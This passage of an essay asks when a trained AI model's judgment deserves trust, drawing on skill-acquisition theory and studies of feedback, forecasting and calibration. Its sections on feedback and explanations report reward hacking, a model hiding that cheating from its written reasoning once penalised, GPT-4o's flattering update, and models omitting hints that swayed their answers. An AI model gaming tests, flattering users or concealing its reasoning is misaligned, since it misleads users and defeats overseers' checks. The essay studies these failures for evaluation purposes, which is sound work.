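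Networks therefore support Simon's view that the process has parts and Dreyfus's view that experts' stated rules are not enough to reproduce it. They show that a system can learn an intuitive skill from examples and still have parts inside, so a grandmaster's learning from examples is no reason to think that her judgment has no parts. But this evidence is most directly about networks, and it doesn't establish whether her brain has similar parts.

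### Does good judgment need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus had another objection, which applies to networks as well as to rules. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, he follows the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in arguing that people acquire skills as dispositions to respond to what a situation calls for, not as representations stored in the mind. What a situation calls for depends partly on a person's body. A tired walker sees a tree stump and a chair as similar because she can sit on either. A network without a body lacks this reason to group them, so it may generalise from its examples in ways that make no sense to us.

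Language models are evidence against a simple version of this objection. They have no bodies, but they can identify a tree stump as a possible seat. A defender of Dreyfus can fairly reply that the models learned this from text written by people who do have bodies, but anyone who makes that reply concedes that a program can acquire this knowledge without a body of its own.

The objection is stronger for cues that nobody has written down. Before the interviews with neonatal nurses, a program trained on medical textbooks would have found nothing about "sick eyes". A program also couldn't learn how a spongy roof feels underfoot from a report that never mentions it. But a program with a camera or a pressure sensor might learn such cues if it also received data on which babies were infected or which roofs collapsed. It would need contact with the world and feedback, but not a human body.

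A body might also matter because it provides feelings. Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus argued that learners become proficient only if they care about how things turn out. Yet in *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus says that emotion provides the reward signal for learning a skill but plays no role while the person performs it. If so, another reward signal might replace emotion in learning. AlphaZero learned from wins, draws and losses, and its training did not require elation or remorse.

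Chess makes this easy because its rules define winning, but no rule defines success for the lawyer who is thinking of becoming a teacher. Whether she feels the change went well will depend on her needs and feelings, including some she can't foresee. A program advising her has no such needs, so it would have to learn what counts as a good outcome from what people write or how they rate its advice. But people might praise wise-sounding advice long before anyone knows whether it was good.

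## When a trained model's judgment deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to a trained model with little change. The task must have valid cues, and training must have given the model accurate feedback on them in many varied cases. Developers train language models with two main kinds of feedback. A program checks the answer on some tasks, and people say how much they like it on others.

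### Feedback from programs and from people

A developer can train a model on mathematics using problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares the results with the correct answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The feedback takes seconds and covers failures as thoroughly as successes.

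However, a grading program can't detect flaws it doesn't test for. A model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and faulty code may pass incomplete tests. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make its code quit before all the tests had run, which the grading program counted as a pass.

No program can check whether a lawyer should become a teacher. For questions like this, developers collect people's ratings of answers and train the model to produce highly rated ones. Such feedback is also fast and plentiful, but it measures whether someone liked the answer. Suppose 100 people ask about their business plans, and 80 of the plans will fail. A model that praises every plan might collect 90 favourable ratings, while one that warns those 80 people might collect 50. Training would favour the first model, and nothing would correct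 it when the businesses closed, which makes this a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as overly flattering. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

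OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Testing the changes separately had missed their combined effect, as with the rash and the fever in the invented illness.

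Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update based on the metrics. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

The testers had apparently noticed something that nobody was scoring, as the neonatal nurses had. But one success is weak evidence that their intuition is reliable, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

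The company also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user later regrets taking bad advice, but less so when she never finds out how the alternative would have turned out.

### Good engineering and poor research

If feedback matters this much, models should be better at work that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that a program can check and work that it can't within the same projects. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and work for days with little help. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents'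 papers as if for a leading conference.

Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing servers and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas. But they dropped those hypotheses after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

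AI reviewers found many of the flaws in the drafts that the authors later found, but listed the most damaging ones alongside minor ones. The agents, like the competent pilot in the Dreyfus brothers' 1980 report, treated them all as about equally important. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

These results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but feedback during the work may explain them as much as feedback during training does. An agent that breaks a server gets an error message and can try again, while an agent that chooses a dull research question gets no such message.

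The study is also small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Another company's model failed in similar ways when they repeated one of the projects with it, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

Models can also be better at using evidence than at finding it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the models received only the documents they needed, they answered 83 to 89 per cent of the questions correctly. When they had to search a folder that also held irrelevant documents, they answered 68 to 81 per cent correctly. The exact figures are uncertain because an audit found that several conclusions depended on how the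 automatic grader marked answers. But every model did worse when it had to find the evidence itself, a task that someone had done for MYCIN.

### Forecasts that events can score

Forecasting requires judgment too, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck.

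On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged about −20, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 0.3 per cent less. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Bots took first, second and fifth places in another Metaculus contest that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

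ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, provides a second comparison. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the test, last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with the AI systems.

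Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters receive the market's current price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, calculated that none of the 527 entrants had convincingly beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. The superforecasters had not convincingly beaten it either. A system could therefore look as good as a superforecaster on these questions by staying close to the market price.

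In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that hard-to-quantify judgment now seems to him a less important part of the job. He used to think forecasting depended on tacit knowledge of how people behave, which would make the bots' success surprising. People often fall back on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while a bot can look up past frequencies for almost every part of a question. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. His work gives him an interest in this conclusion, but it fits how some of the best systems operate. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on them, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer.

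### Confidence in models and in people

People are often surer of their predictions than they should be. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident too. On average, they were 88 per cent confident and right 79 per cent of the time. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

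In one test, researchers told each model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that its guess was within a required margin. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent, but the true probability was about 10 per cent. Over the whole test, models that reason in writing before answering estimated their chances of being right much more accurately. Their confidence averaged 53.5 per cent and the true probability 54.2 per cent, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 per cent for the other models.

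A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, though two of the models scored better than the human tester. One reason may be that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to its answer more than whether the answer is right, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports. Human confidence is a similarly imperfect guide to whether an answer is right.

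Researchers can look inside a model, though, for a better signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a probe that used a model's internal numbers to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. The probe was well calibrated on factual questions where the model's stated confidence was too high. The researchers then trained models to state the probe's estimate. In one model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18 percentage points to 2 on the kind of questions used in training, and from 54 to 11 on other kinds. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a different kind of training led a model to express low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, without making its reasoning less accurate.

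This is some of the best evidence for the proposal by Johnson and colleagues, because researchers improved one part of metacognition by training it separately. But they used questions with known answers, so nobody could use the same method to calibrate a model's confidence about the lawyer's career.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

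Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a comparable experiment with language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Results for newer models may differ.

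Written reasoning can still be revealing. The model that made its code quit early often wrote that it meant to. But when Baker and colleagues penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Training a model to give explanations that look good can therefore make those explanations less informative.

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that it changed any one shopper's choice, because a shopper can't choose again with no memory of the first time. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, with and without the hint, with no memory carried over between attempts. They can then check the model's explanation against its answers.

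### What reruns and copies add

The makers of forecasting bots already use this. The Hindustan Times describes how they give a bot only the information available before a past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again. A careless developer can be misled if that information includes news of the outcome.

Developers can also test a model on far more cases than they could give a human expert, such as a cardiologist. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below one in 1,000.

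Every copy of a model has the same track record and the same blind spots. Averaging 29 runs of one model therefore helps less than averaging Goldberg's 29 clinicians did, because it removes random variation but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A track record can also stop applying when a model is updated, as when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users more.

When outcomes are available, testing a model on enough of them can make it less important to know how it was trained. But if developers have no outcomes to train on for a task, they usually have none to test on either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are then one of the few guides to whether a model is likely to have any skill at the task.

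### Checklists and overall grades

When no outcome is available, developers often have a person or another model grade the answers. The grader can give one overall score or work through a checklist. Jonathan Cook and colleagues compared the two in *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024). They had a language model turn each request into yes/no questions, such as whether a letter stayed within its word limit, and then answer them for a response. These grades agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.4 per cent when a model scored responses directly. Checklists also raised agreement among human graders from 0.194 to 0.256, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

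The improvement was modest, and agreement was low in both cases. People who agree so little may be looking for different things in an answer, so a grader that matches their preferences does not necessarily pick the better answer.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues scored a small model's responses on each item of a checklist and used the combined score as the reward in training. This was the only method they tried that improved the model's performance on all five benchmarks. One of these benchmarks compares whole responses, so training on the parts also improved the overall result. But the method was designed for following instructions, and an instruction to write a polite letter of 200 words already lists what to check. The experiment gives much less reason to expect a checklist for wisdom to work.

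In 1999 Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced ones interview actors playing patients. Examiners gave the experienced doctors the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. Perhaps these doctors skipped questions they did not need, as the Dreyfus brothers would expect, and lost marks for it. But their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the students', so their higher overall ratings may have reflected a confident manner. A model trained on the checklist scores might learn to ask every question on the list, and one trained on the overall ratings might learn to sound experienced.

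### Finding a bug

Suppose a company wants a model to review changes to its software. An engineer can easily check the model's claim that it has found and fixed a bug by confirming that the program failed before the fix, works after it and still does everything else it should. The code and error messages are valid cues, and training on code can provide accurate feedback if the tests are good.

The claim that a change contains no bug is harder to check, because a missed bug may go unnoticed for months. The company could test the model on old changes whose bugs were found only after its training ended, and count its misses and false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such changes contain a serious bug, and the model flags 18 of them along with 98 others. Only about 16 per cent of its 116 alarms are real, but just two of the 884 changes it passes have a serious bug.

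Whether that is good enough depends on the software. A game company might be willing to check 116 alarms and miss two bugs, but a pacemaker company could not accept the missed bugs. Both companies would need to test the model on code like their own, using tests the model could not see or alter, and retest whenever the model changed.

### Choosing a research direction

A narrow part of this task also has checkable answers. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On a set of language-processing ideas, their system was right 64.4 per cent of the time, while human experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The comparison was small, but it suggests that this part of the task has valid cues and that experience had not taught the experts to use them.

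Whether a direction is worth a year's work is much harder to judge, because the answer may take years to emerge and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Reviewers give a verdict sooner, but it is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major AI conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A model trained on such verdicts would get noisy feedback, and it might learn to write proposals that impress reviewers, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users.

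A laboratory would need something like Kirgis and colleagues' experiment on dozens of questions to justify trusting a model to choose its research programme. Human researchers would work on the same questions with the same resources, and graders would not know who had written each paper. Some years later, the laboratory would also have to check which results had held up and proved useful to others. No one has published such a test. Until someone does, a laboratory has good reason to let models run its experiments but little reason to let them choose its programme. The experts' predictions were about as accurate as a coin toss, which is a reason to test the laboratory's senior researchers too. They and the model could record predictions about the same proposals before anyone carries them out.
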